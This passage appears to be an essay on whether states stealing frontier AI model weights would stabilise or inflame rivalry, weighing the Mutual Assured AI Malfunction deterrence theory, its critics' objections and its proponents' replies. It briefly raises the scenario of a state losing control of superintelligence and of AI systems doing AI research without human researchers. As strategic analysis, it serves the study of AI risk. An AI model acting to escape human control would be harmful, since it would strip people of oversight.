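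A reasonable argument for keeping rules deliberately vague is that precise ones show a thief what is still allowed. If governments outlawed only the theft of unreleased models, for example, intelligence services could conclude that they were free to steal released ones. AI Frontiers points out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and that no rival has tried to find it. Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which have no exact rule for when to shoot down nearby Russian aircraft but still discourage Russia from going further.

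However, those threats concern acts that everyone would notice, and the governments making them have an obvious reason to respond. A thief can copy a file without anyone noticing, and after past thefts American officials have said openly that they would have done the same. Uncertainty about the response deters a thief only if the thief thinks a severe one is possible.

A state can threaten a specific response to theft without taking a position on whether the theft breaks international law. Before Xi's visit in 2015, the United States threatened sanctions under its own law without claiming that China had broken an international rule, and China made a promise it had not made before. A victim state could likewise announce that it would cut off chips and computing power to any state it caught with stolen weights, without saying whether the theft was unlawful. This would avoid restricting its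 own spying and might deter more than a legal declaration would, if it carried out the threat.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state might steal model weights to use them itself, or because it fears what the developer's country would do as the only one to have them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on that fear. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

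In their view, a state that alone controlled superintelligence might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, a government should expect any attempt to race ahead to fail, which gives it a reason not to try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

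One example ladder of steps that a rival might climb begins with spying on a developer's messages and staff, then moves through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The theft of model weights is on the second rung, with covert attacks on training runs, although most lawyers would class it with spying.

### Whether theft would calm the rivalry

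This placement makes some sense if what matters is the gap between the two states. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* defends the theory and calls the theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows that gap. Wildeford and Delaney use a related point against the theory. If China can steal the leading model, it can stay competitive, so it has less reason to fear American domination and therefore less reason to attack. Conversely, according to AI Frontiers, countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of either disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

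Theft would calm the rivalry only if the thief could use the model. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. With identical weights, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the model as China. If those copies were doing AI research, the United States would soon be ahead again, and China would have to keep stealing to keep up.

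The situation also has to stay stable once the victim learns of the theft. A developer whose lead has just vanished may rush out its next model and cut back on safety testing. If the victim doesn't learn of the theft, only the thief is reassured. The victim's government still believes that it alone has the model and may behave more aggressively than it would if it knew about the theft.

Discovering the intruders halfway through the theft could be even more dangerous. In the running case, the developer might find them on day 18 with access to the servers that hold the weights. Someone who can copy a file may also be able to alter it or plant software that ruins the next training run. The victim's government would have to guess whether the acting state intended theft or sabotage, and if it feared sabotage, it might retaliate against what was only a theft.

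Theft seems more likely to ease tensions than to raise them while AI improves gradually and a copy keeps the follower a few months behind. The reverse seems likely when AI systems do most AI research, because a small difference in computing power or timing could then grow quickly.

### Objections to the theory

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work like nuclear deterrence. They list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation credible and find that AI clearly lacks four of them. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, so there is no obvious line that a rival must not cross. Other states may not see how far it has got. They may not know who carried out an attack. Governments do not yet share an understanding that they are in this situation. The other three conditions are uncertain: whether a state could still strike back after an attack, whether its strike would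 succeed, and whether it could keep control of its own AI.

They also question whether a threat of sabotage is believable. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If the Chinese government took this seriously, it might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it finishes. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if no one knows who did it, so the threat doesn't depend on attribution. They propose drawing the missing line at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years,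 which would leave time to act.

The reply about attribution is sound, and anonymity might even make sabotage more likely, because the saboteur could hope to escape retaliation. But the reply does not settle whether a government would dare to attack, or whether an attack would delay the project for long. In a later assessment, Delaney put the chance that China would expect to be disempowered at about 70 per cent, the chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

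Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, think that protecting weights against a superpower is implausible, and that trying could take years, drive away the many foreign researchers on whom American companies depend, and alarm rivals. They would instead protect weights against terrorists and disloyal insiders, and they consider the public release of a model that could help build biological weapons potentially far worse than its theft by a rival state. Delaney concludes that a government that favours MAIM should not pursue SL5, because weaker security would let its rivals see what it is doing and give them milder options than missiles.

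A victim state that follows that advice gives up the part of the calculation it can change most. It also relies on the state that stole the weights to keep them secure. If that state stores them badly, a criminal group could steal them, and they could end up public after all.
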